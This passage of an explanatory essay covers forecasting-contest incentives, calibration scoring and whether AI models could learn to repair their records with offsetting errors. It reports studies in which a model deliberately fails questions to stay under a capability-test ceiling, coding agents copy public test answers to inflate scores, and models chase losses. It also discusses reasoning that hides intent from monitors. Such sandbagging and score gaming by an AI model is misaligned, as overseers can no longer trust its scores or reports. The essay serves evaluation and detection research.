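The final balance is the starting money plus all profits and minus all losses. If the agent overpaid for drinks in March, it cannot recover the money by underpricing them in April. The loss still matters because a business with little cash can't buy much stock. An agent trying to maximize its expected balance should account for that limit, but should not gamble merely to recover the loss.

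An agent trying to finish first or reach a particular balance may need to gamble. Ranking a trading contest by the Sharpe ratio adds a different incentive, because a trader with a bad record can improve the ratio by borrowing to make later returns larger.

| Benchmark or contest | Aggregate | Can the entrant follow its record? | What can pay after a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Weighted level scores, with caps, averaged over games | It can count its actions, but not read its score in competition runs | Efficient play on later levels |
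| StreamBench | Average success | Yes, from the feedback after each task | Nothing beyond doing each task well |
| GameWorld | Average success or progress | It sees the screen during each task | Nothing beyond doing each task well |
| AI GameStore | Geometric mean of game scores | It can keep notes within a game | Good results in other games |
| ForecastBench | Adjusted average Brier score | Its developer can, once questions resolve | Nothing beyond honest forecasts |
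| Prophet Arena | Average Brier score or betting return | Its developer can, once events resolve | Nothing beyond good separate forecasts |
| Metaculus AI tournaments | Sum of peer scores, squared for prizes | Its developer can, from the leaderboard | Extreme forecasts, if the total is near zero |
| Vending-Bench | Final balance | Yes, by checking the account | Only good business, unless rank matters |
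| Trading contest ranked by Sharpe ratio | Average return ÷ standard deviation | Yes, from its account history | Higher leverage |

The last column assumes that entrants want the best expected aggregate score or, in the Metaculus tournaments, the most prize money, but developers often want first place instead.

### Why rank makes the record matter

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize, which goes to whoever scores better. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825,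 but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

This first exaggeration does not depend on earlier scores. Once the forecasters have answered other questions, the best forecast also depends on the gap between their total Brier scores. The table shows, for different gaps, a forecaster's chance of winning when they believe the probability on the last question is 80% and their rival says 90%.

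| Position before the last question | Says 50% | Says 80% | Says 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ahead | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Level | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 behind | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A forecaster who is slightly ahead can report what she believes, but one who is far behind needs the event not to happen and the rival's 90% to be heavily penalised, so she moves her own forecast towards the less likely outcome. On average, her false 50% adds another 0.09 to her Brier total rather than cancelling her earlier errors. It helps her only because she loses nothing by falling further behind.

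Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. He had no running score to respond to, but an entrant who had one could use it in the same search.

Witkowski and colleagues note that the incentive to exaggerate exists for any number of events, though forecasters have often hoped that with many questions, skill would outweigh luck and make such strategies unimportant. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that consistent misreporting can persist in larger contests, but that under some conditions forecasts stay close to the truth.

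### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. There are only as many possible winners as entrants but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some changes to a forecast cannot affect who wins. A lottery avoids this because even a small change in a forecast can change the odds of winning.

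Their first design, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), starts by giving each of n entrants an equal chance. For a single event, it then adjusts the chance according to how the entrant's score compares with the others':

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score can be 1 minus the Brier penalty, so that higher is better. In the two-person contest above, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

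When there are several events, ELF averages these chances across them and draws one winner at the end. This makes the chance of winning an additive metric, so an entrant who is behind has no reason to offset old errors or gamble.

The drawback of ELF is that it often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. No entrant can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, which is 2% in a contest with 100 entrants, and in practice the chances are much closer to equal. A more accurate forecaster still always has a better chance than a less accurate one. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters and under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty can choose the better forecaster more often.

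Their second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, so a better forecaster has many chances to benefit from being more accurate. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while the other always says 60%. The following chances of choosing the better forecaster assume the events are independent and neither forecaster changes strategy.

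| Rule | After 100 events | After 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Best total Brier score | about 99% | almost 100% |
| ELF | 52% | 52% |
| I-ELF | about 66% | about 90% |

I-ELF gets closer to certainty of picking the best entrant as the number of events grows, but it needs far more events than a contest that picks the entrant with the best total. Unlike ELF, it guarantees honesty only if entrants believe that the events are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about another.

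Both designs can work when events resolve one at a time, as they do on most live leaderboards. With I-ELF, the organisers must wait until all forecasts are in before drawing any winners. Entrants may see the outcomes and each other's earlier forecasts, but not how many lotteries they have already won.

A similar lottery suits contests based on an account balance. Witkowski and colleagues point out that traders competing for the highest balance in a play-money market have the same incentive to take excessive risks. If the organisers instead award one prize at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their final balance, traders do best by maximising their expected balance. This works as long as no money leaves the market, because the total then stays fixed and each extra dollar adds the same amount to a trader's chance of winning.

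## Do AI models make offsetting errors, and could training teach them to?

No published experiment appears to show a language model giving a worse answer in order to repair a record it can see. The question is still open because researchers do not seem to have run a direct test, in which a model makes a series of forecasts, sees each outcome and is told that its calibration counts. The closest experiments study models that answer wrongly to stay under a score ceiling, take risks after losing money, or cheat to raise a score that a user keeps asking about.

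These experiments do not all measure the same thing. A model may be able to steer a total but have no incentive to, or it may have the incentive but act on it only when someone suggests doing so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI deception, similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which it can show when instructed, from its propensity, its tendency to do something without instruction.

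### Wrong answers under a score ceiling

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, showed a model a count of its right answers and gave it a reason to get the next question wrong. They ran this test only on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, using data-analysis questions. In the system prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to help users of a data platform, and that its developers would modify it if it scored too high on a test of dangerous capabilities. A note above each question presented it as item 15 of 20 in such a test, with 10 answers accepted so far and a ceiling of 10, so one more right answer would take the model over the ceiling.

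Haroen and colleagues counted an answer as deliberately wrong only if the model had answered the same question correctly without the note and a second AI model, after reading the transcript, judged the failure intentional. Kimi K2.6 deliberately failed 43% of the questions with the note and none without it.

The model often suspected that the note was a trick, so Haroen and colleagues trained it on invented documents that described the test as real. The rate of deliberate failure then rose to 96%. The training seems to have worked mainly by removing doubt, since before the training the model failed on purpose in about 95% of the cases where it accepted the note in its reasoning, but in only 6% of the cases where it doubted the note.

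So Kimi K2.6 can fail on purpose when it believes that a high score would harm its goal. The experiment does not show that the model used the count. Every note gave the same numbers and included the statement that the model needed "to score low on this item". A model that ignored the numbers and obeyed that statement would have produced the same results. The system prompt also contained instructions to underperform on dangerous-capability tests and hide it. Haroen and colleagues had first tested 13 open-weight models without such instructions and found none that concealed bad behaviour from evaluators.

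Even if the model did use the count, it was sandbagging, not making an offsetting error, because it was holding its score down.

Summerfield and colleagues describe an earlier test that used a score threshold. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model then did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another early study, researchers simply instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information.

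Summerfield and colleagues object that the second result may show only that models follow instructions. The threshold test is less direct, but its researchers also supplied both the goal and the reason to fail. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model also wavers between the desserts, its wavering in the alarming version is weak evidence of a hidden plan.

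Some tests also make deliberate failure easier than others. When a question asks for a figure, almost any invented figure is wrong. On a multiple-choice question, a model can fail reliably only if it recognises the right option and avoids it, which would push its score below random guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to underperform did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 test conditions. One of them, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured certain positions in the list, choosing option E or F 58% of the time, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). It was following the instruction without using whatever it knew about the answers.

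### When a running total makes failure worthwhile

A score ceiling can give an agent a reason to fail even if nobody suggests failing. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) worked out the best strategy for a simple simulated agent, not a language model. In each of 50 rounds, the agent chooses one of five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. The agent tries to score points, but the evaluator shuts it down if its total reaches 1,000. If it stays below that ceiling, it gets further rounds without supervision.

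An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would reach the ceiling in about 13 rounds. The best strategy is to take that action for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then switch to a mixture of lower-scoring ones. With a ceiling of 200, the best strategy is to switch to the lowest-scoring action much sooner.

Suppose the agent has 950 points in the last supervised round and 100 unsupervised rounds left. If it reaches the ceiling, it loses the 950 points and the 7,840 it would expect to earn later. Cutting the chance of reaching the ceiling by one percentage point is therefore worth about 88 points, more than the highest-scoring action earns in an average round.

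This agent responds to its record, since an action that is best at 100 points can be a mistake at 950. But Dyer and colleagues calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do with a goal they gave it. Their calculation doesn't show whether a language model would have such a goal or work out the strategy.

### Bets after a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The models could see their balance and stop at any time. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the models lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, and their best choice was to stop at once.

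When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. In those games, the share of their balance they bet also rose by an average of 58% after a loss, compared with 10% when the bet was fixed.

Part of that rise occurs because a loss leaves the model with less money. A model that bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised its share by a quarter, from 20% to 25%, without raising its bet. Lee and colleagues therefore read the figure as a measure of risk after a loss, not of larger bets. When models chose their bets, the share also rose by 28% after a win, which does not look like an attempt to recover losses. Because Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, even a model that varied its bets at random would show an average rise after both wins and losses.

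A follow-up experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B gives better evidence that the freedom to react matters. When the experimenters set the stake at $70 in every round, the model usually stopped after its first loss, so it went bankrupt in only 2% of games. It went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. In a related comparison, however, the model placed no bet in 44 of 100 fixed-stake games, so part of the difference may come from whether it started playing.

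Targets also made the models take more risk. In a second game, Lee and colleagues offered a safe exit and three losing gambles. Prompts that asked the models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while an instruction to maximise their reward had almost no effect. An agent short of a fixed target, such as a pass mark, can have good reason to gamble. But models given the goal-setting prompts raised their targets during play in about half of the games, so reaching a target often did not make them stop.

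Because the final balance is an additive score, earlier losses gave the models no reason to place another losing bet. These bets lowered the expected total, so they were not offsetting errors. They do suggest that a visible record can influence a model's choices even when nobody has told it to recover its losses and reacting doesn't help. Lee and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2024 and 2025, and the models differed greatly, so the rates may not carry over to stronger ones.

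### Cheating for a visible score

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that models will pursue a visible score at the expense of the real task. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 agents to build machine-learning systems for 34 tasks. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the latest public score and demanded a better one. The agents' files included the answers to the public test, but not to a second, private test of whether the system worked on new data.

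In 403 of 1,326 runs, an agent used the public answers as a shortcut, typically by copying them or training its system on them. Twelve of the 13 agents did so at least once. GPT-5.4 did it in 97% of its runs, and more capable agents generally did it more often. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers for a task on recognising historical Japanese characters and got a public F1 of 1.00 and a private F1 of 0.00.

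The user's messages asked for a higher score but did not suggest copying. In tests with four of the agents, the first shortcut still came sooner when the user was insistent (round 4 on average) than when the user was polite (round 20). An explicit ban on using the public answers cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 100% to 8.3% (one run in 12), while a milder reminder to treat the answers as a held-out test left it at 75%. Some agents may have thought copying was allowed, but the milder reminder should have made most of them doubt it.

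Each round's score replaced the previous one, so a perfect result in round 4 did not have to make up for a poor one in round 3. Copying the answers also raises a score under any scoring formula. The experiment therefore shows that the agents were inclined to chase a score, but not whether they would notice that errors can cancel and exploit it.

### Rewards for single answers

Training could create that inclination. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, gives each a reward and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. What the model can learn depends on how much of its record it sees and on which answers share a reward.

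The simplest scheme rewards each answer separately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to state q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

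The extra point for correctness is necessary because the Brier penalty alone can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. Under that penalty, an honest model that is 60% sure expects a reward of −0.24, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models can learn to do this. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on questions that were harder when the sources needed to answer them were missing.

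| Reward | Expected reward at honest confidence p | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score only | p² − p | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a double Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative when p is below 50%, so the model gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. This fits the table, where accuracy fell by about half on medium and hard questions but much less on easy ones. Tan and colleagues found that the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

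The formula does not predict exactly what a model will learn. On one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty barely changed the model's accuracy, even on hard problems that it solved only about a third of the time. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level, including on easy problems that the model otherwise solved more than half the time.

These wrong answers come from a fixed distortion that the model learns, such as giving up on hard questions. The model applies it whether its earlier answers were right or wrong, so none of these wrong answers is an offsetting error.

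RLCR also shows that a developer can get a good aggregate score without rewarding that score. Damani and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with RLCR and compared it with a version rewarded only for correctness. On one set of questions, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other version, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The researchers used ECE to evaluate the model but did not include it in the reward, so the model had no incentive to offset one error with another.

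### Rewards computed over separate conversations

A developer might instead train on the aggregate itself. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes testing a model on a set of factual questions at each stage of training and penalising it if its ECE exceeds the original model's by more than a fixed margin.

If the model answers each question in a separate conversation, it cannot see how it did on the others, so it cannot learn to lower its confidence on one question in response to overconfidence on the last. The training process reacts to the measured error, much as the robot's penalty for breaking a limit rose after each violation. But the resulting change affects all of the model's later conversations, whatever happened in any one of them.

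Rewarding a model for low ECE over a whole batch can still teach it a fixed distortion, even if it never sees its track record. The model can lower its ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, much as the forecaster in Qiao and Valiant's example did by saying 55% every time. Users could then no longer tell from the stated confidence which answers to trust.

Grouping answers to the same question can cause a different problem. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers to a question and rewards the model when the agreement between them matches their correctness. When one answer is right, the others are wrong, and no two agree, the lack of agreement suggests low confidence, which is appropriate for the wrong answers but not for the right one. The right answer therefore gets the lowest reward, and training makes it less likely. To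 counter this, the paper adds a point for correctness and gives the calibration reward a weight below 1 early in training, when isolated right answers are common.

### Rewards computed over one long episode

The situation changes when the model makes several forecasts in one conversation, sees the outcomes as it goes and receives one reward at the end. Suppose it forecasts a fair coin toss and then an event it knows will happen, and the penalty is A², the square of the accumulated imbalance.

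If the two forecasts took place in separate conversations, the expected penalty would be

0.25 + (first forecast + second forecast − 1.5)²

Honest forecasts of 50% and 100% give the lowest possible value of the penalty, 0.25. False forecasts of 70% and 80% give the same value, because the first is 20 points too high and the second is 20 points too low. The penalty therefore neither favours nor corrects this distortion.

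In a single conversation, the model can reduce the penalty to zero. It first forecasts heads at 100%. If the coin lands heads, A is zero, and the model forecasts the certain event at its true probability of 100%. If the coin lands tails, A is 1, and the model forecasts the certain event at 0%, which brings A back to zero. The expected total Brier score rises from 0.25 to 1.

This strategy contains both kinds of misreport. The model always exaggerates the chance of heads, which is a fixed distortion, and it gives a low forecast for the certain event only after tails, which is an offsetting error. Training could teach it to do both because the conversation includes the outcome of the toss. After tails, a low forecast for the certain event gets a higher reward than an honest one, so training makes the low forecast more likely in conversations where the toss lands tails.

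The same thing could happen over several conversations if the model kept a memory. An agent that records its forecasts and their outcomes can consult them before the next task, and a reward based on all the tasks together would give it a reason to do so. A reward that simply added up Brier scores would not create this incentive.

Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues rewarded single answers, so their models could not have learned this strategy from the reward.

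### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that stops an agent from learning to take an action to earn a later reward. The developer rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much it improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to plan, but only through steps that the overseer considers useful.

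Myopic training would prevent the exaggerated first forecast in the coin example if the immediate reward at each step were the reduction in A², leaving aside the overseer's approval for now. Before the toss, the expected value of A² is lowest if the model says 50%. Saying 100% helps only because later forecasts can bring A² back down, and myopic training gives the first forecast no credit for that.

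Myopic training would still teach the model to misreport the certain event, because the reward comes in the same step as the false forecast. If the model honestly says 50% for the coin and it lands tails, A is 0.5. Saying 100% for the certain event then leaves A unchanged and earns nothing, while saying 50% brings A to zero and earns a reward of 0.25.

The developer could remove that incentive too by basing the immediate reward on each forecast's Brier score, which does not depend on the record. The overseer's approval could also help if the overseer recognises the false forecast and penalises it by more than the agent gains from repairing the record. An overseer who cared only about the final calibration graph might approve of the false forecast.

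*MONA* presents its method as a way to replace cheating over several steps with cheating within a single step, which is easier to address. This helps in the example because an overseer who looks at the inflated coin forecast alone may mistake it for an honest error of judgement, whereas one who knows that an event is certain can see that a 50% forecast is wrong.

### Could a reward for corrections teach a model to err first?

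Training might also reward a model for making a mistake that it can correct later. This is a conjecture, and no experiment appears to have shown it in a language model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the general worry with a cleaning robot that earns a reward for clearing up messes and so creates more of them.

Suppose a grader gives 8 points for a correct reply, 5 for a reply with a small mistake and 10 for a reply that openly corrects an earlier mistake. Two correct replies earn 16 points, while a mistake followed by a correction earns 15. If the grader gives the small mistake 7 points instead of 5, the second total rises to 17. Making the mistake and correcting it then scores higher than two correct replies, because the mistake loses 1 point and the correction gains 2.

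The model can learn this strategy only if training credits the first reply with the reward for the second. If the developer rewards each reply separately, training encourages the model to correct mistakes it finds, but not to plant them. MONA would block the strategy in the same way, unless the overseer approved of the mistake.

Even when each reply has its own reward, training could conceivably teach a model, more slowly, to make small mistakes and then correct them. If developers use a model's conversations as starting points for its next round of training, a model that often makes small mistakes will produce more conversations with something to correct. The habit could then spread over several rounds, although no single reply earned a reward for the mistake. This would require the extra reward for corrections to outweigh the penalties for the mistakes in every round.

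## How can an evaluator tell that a record has been repaired?

An evaluator who controls what an agent sees can test directly for offsetting errors by changing the record shown to the agent while keeping the question the same. With only a finished log, the evaluator can check whether new errors tend to offset the imbalance from earlier ones. A calibration score that improves while the Brier score worsens is weaker evidence, but checking for it requires only those two scores.

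### Changing the record

Suppose an evaluator prepares two records of ten forecasts at 80%. Eight of the events happened in the balanced record and five in the record with a deficit, but the records are otherwise identical. The evaluator shows each record to a fresh copy of the agent, tells both copies that the final score will be the expected calibration error (ECE) over all forecasts, and asks them the same new question. The copies remember nothing else, so if their answers differ consistently over many questions, the record caused the difference.

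On ordinary forecasting questions, such a difference doesn't show that the agent is repairing its record. An agent trying to bring the imbalance back to zero would lower its next forecast after a deficit, but an honest copy might also lower it to recalibrate, because the deficit is evidence of overconfidence.

The evaluator can tell these motives apart by asking questions whose answers the agent can look up, such as whether a team won last Saturday when the agent has the league's results. An agent that has been overconfident about uncertain events still has no reason to doubt a results page, so an honest copy should answer 100% or 0% whatever its record. If the copy with the deficit looks up a win and then gives it an 80% chance, it is not recalibrating.

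A bad record might also make an agent cautious about everything. The evaluator can check for this by including questions whose answer the agent knows is "no". A cautious agent would move towards the middle on every question, perhaps from 100% to 90% and from 0% to 10%. An agent repairing the deficit needs extra successes in its 80% group, so it would misstate its confidence only when it knows the answer is "yes". Entering a known "no" at 80% would make the deficit worse.

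Another control works even when nobody knows the correct answer. The evaluator shows the same two records to more copies of the agent but tells them that a new scoring period has just begun. Honest recalibration is then their only reason to answer differently.

The agent also has to believe the record, as Haroen and colleagues found with Kimi K2.6 and its score ceiling. An evaluator can avoid inventing records by using stretches of the agent's real forecasts, because some will be balanced by chance and others will have too few successes. Haroen and colleagues' set-up could become a changed-record test if half the copies saw a count of 3 accepted answers instead of 10 and the note no longer told the model to score low.

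### How many questions the test needs

Each question gives a pair of answers, one from each copy. The number of pairs needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ shift to detect)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the record has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the evaluator wants to detect an average shift of 5 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 9, or about 71 pairs.

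Rare but large misstatements would produce exactly these figures. If both copies give 100% in nine pairs out of ten, and the copy with the deficit gives 50% in the tenth, the average difference is 5 points and the standard deviation is 15. The evaluator would then expect about seven false answers in 71 pairs, few enough to read one by one.

Smaller shifts take many more pairs to detect, about 442 for a 2-point shift. Adding the control with a new scoring period also raises the number, because the evaluator then compares two differences, each with its own random variation. With that control, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 142 questions, each put to four copies.

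### Looking for reversals in a log

The changed-record test shows what an agent would do, but not whether it repaired a particular record in the past. For that, the evaluator can take the log and calculate the error of each forecast (forecast minus outcome) and the accumulated imbalance A just before it. A regression then estimates how the errors depend on the imbalance:

error = a + b × (A before the forecast)

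For an honest, well-calibrated forecaster, the true value of b is zero, because the expected error is zero whatever the earlier errors were. A forecaster who follows the p − A rule for squared bias has a b of −1 wherever the full correction is possible. One who corrects a tenth of the imbalance each time has a b of −0.1.

Even an honest log will usually give a negative estimate of b. If A peaks before the end of the log, it must fall afterwards, and in a regression the fall looks like correction. Over 100 honest forecasts on similar questions, the estimate averages about −0.05. An evaluator who applied the usual one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly flag nearly half of honest forecasters.

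The evaluator can solve this problem by simulation. They keep the stated forecasts and, several thousand times, draw new outcomes at random with those probabilities and recalculate b. The reversals in the log are unusual only if the real b is lower than nearly all the simulated values.

A good outside estimate of each probability, such as a prediction market's price, makes the test more sensitive. An honest 80% forecast misses the outcome by either 20 or 80 points, so a misstatement of 5 points is hard to detect. Replacing the error with the difference between the forecast and the market price removes most of this noise and most of the spurious negative slope.

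If the score is ECE, the evaluator should also calculate the imbalance separately for each stated probability. A surplus of successes at 60% can cancel a deficit at 80% in the total, but ECE counts both gaps, so the agent has a reason to repair both.

### What judges, loan officers and umpires do

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, used a similar regression to find out whether people's decisions depend on the ones they have just made:

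decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls

A decision counts as 1 ("yes") if a judge grants asylum, a loan officer approves a loan or a baseball umpire calls a pitch a strike, and as 0 ("no") otherwise. β₁ is the probability of a "yes" after another "yes" minus its probability after a "no", so a β₁ of −0.03 means that a "yes" is three percentage points less likely after another "yes". If cases come in random order and are decided only on their merits, β₁ is zero.

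| Who decided | How the study allowed for the merits of each case | Change after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 357 US asylum judges | Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges took them in order of filing | −0.5 points overall, and −3.3 for similar cases on the same day, leaving out very strict or lenient judges |
| Loan officers in an Indian experiment | Experimenters shuffled the files and knew which loans had performed well | −8 points when pay did not depend on accuracy, and −23 among officers with moderate approval rates |
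| 127 baseball umpires | Cameras recorded where each pitch crossed the plate | −0.9 points, and −2.1 after two strikes on consecutive pitches compared with two non-strikes |

The regression needs to account for some judges being much more lenient than others. If it ignores this, successive decisions look positively related, because lenient judges grant so many requests. If it subtracts each judge's average, it creates a small negative relation, because that average includes the decision under study. Chen and colleagues therefore used averages that left out the current decision. An evaluator who pools logs from several AI models faces the same problem.

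Alternating decisions can also be a sensible response to the order of the cases. Most sessions in the loan experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one slightly less likely to be good, and officers who noticed could have used this. Chen and colleagues argue that they didn't, because officers with stronger financial incentives for accuracy had more reason to use the pattern but alternated less. A benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers can create a similar pattern, so an evaluator should check whether the correct answers alternate before attributing the alternation to the agent.

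### Why reversals don't prove intent

None of these people had an aggregate score to repair. The loan officers knew their banks would see only their overall accuracy, not the order of their decisions, so alternating could not make them look better. Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is unlikely to continue, but they could not rule out contrast effects, in which an average case looks weak after a strong one.

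A study tested whether umpires were making up for earlier mistakes. If they were, reversals should have been strongest after wrong calls, but they were stronger after correct ones. Algorithms such as Foster and Hart's also produce reversals, even though they have no private belief to misreport.

In the study, judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials. Their grant rate after a grant followed by a denial was not clearly different from the rate after two denials, although both mixed sequences contain one grant. The judges were therefore reacting to the latest decision rather than keeping to a quota. An agent that steers by A should react to the total regardless of order, so an evaluator can narrow down the cause by adding the latest outcome to the regression and checking whether it or the total matters.

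An evaluator can also check which kinds of questions the reversals occur on. The umpires' reversals were ten to fifteen times larger on pitches near the edge of the strike zone than on obvious ones, as one would expect if a mistaken hunch sways close decisions. A forecaster repairing a record can use even an event whose outcome is certain, as in the three-event example by Haghtalab and colleagues. Reversals on questions that the agent can look up are therefore much harder to explain as a gambler's fallacy. If they also disappear when the evaluator switches from ECE to the average Brier score, the scoring is probably the cause.

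### Comparing calibration with the Brier score

The forecaster described earlier gave ten events an 80% chance, saw five happen, and then entered fifteen certain events at 80%. The complete record is perfectly calibrated, but the observed frequency was 30 points below the forecast in the first part and 20 points above it in the second. A forecaster who had learned from the first ten events would have been well calibrated in the second part.

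Changes in the Brier score over time are harder to interpret. In this example, the average improves from 0.34 over the first ten forecasts to 0.04 over the next fifteen because the later events were so easy to predict. The evaluator can see the loss of accuracy only by comparing questions of similar difficulty, such as events that were certain to happen, which the forecaster used to enter at 100% and now enters at 80%.

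The evaluator can also split the average Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration term − refinement term + outcome term

The calibration term is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The refinement term is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. The outcome term depends only on the overall frequency, so the forecaster can't change it.

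| Label on the fifteen certain events | Calibration term | Refinement term | Outcome term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The repair removes the calibration error by grouping doubtful events with certain ones, which worsens refinement more than it improves calibration. If the forecaster had honestly relabelled the doubtful events as 60%, they would have stayed in a separate group and the refinement term would not have changed. A fall in both the calibration and refinement terms on comparable questions is therefore a better warning sign than a change in the Brier score alone.

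A record's calibration can improve while its Brier score gets worse even if nobody has repaired it. Calibration tends to improve as a record grows because luck averages out. For an honest forecaster predicting coin tosses, the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency is about 4 points after 100 tosses and 2 after 400. If the later questions are also harder, the Brier score gets worse at the same time.

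### What written reasoning can add

Many AI models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. If a model writes that it will forecast 80% for an event it considers certain because too few of its 80% forecasts have come true, the evaluator has direct evidence of its purpose. The best chains of thought to check are from pairs in the changed-record test where the copies gave different answers.

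If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention its record, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't repair it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For one kind of hint, the rate across all models was only 35.5%. Young also cites an earlier experiment in which training made models use hints more often to earn rewards, yet they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A model that had learned through training to repair its record might mention it just as rarely.

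Comparing the reasoning in each pair may not help either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. When the answers were opposite, the two pieces of written reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as when the answers matched. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

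*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways readable reasoning can mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification, do its real computation alongside words that don't describe it, or hide information in its choice of words. Separate tests exist for each problem, but no single test detects all three.

Repairing a record also takes very little reasoning, since under squared bias the agent only has to subtract A from p. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported that evaluators are substantially less able to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any. OpenAI's researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement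 learning can give a model more control over what it writes. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

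## Can a calibration measure be made proof against offsetting?

An evaluator can remove any incentive to offset errors if forecasters submit independent forecasts before they see any outcome. If outcomes arrive one at a time, no useful calibration measure removes the incentive completely, but researchers have designed measures that leave forecasters very little to gain from offsetting.

### Why the Brier score doesn't settle the matter

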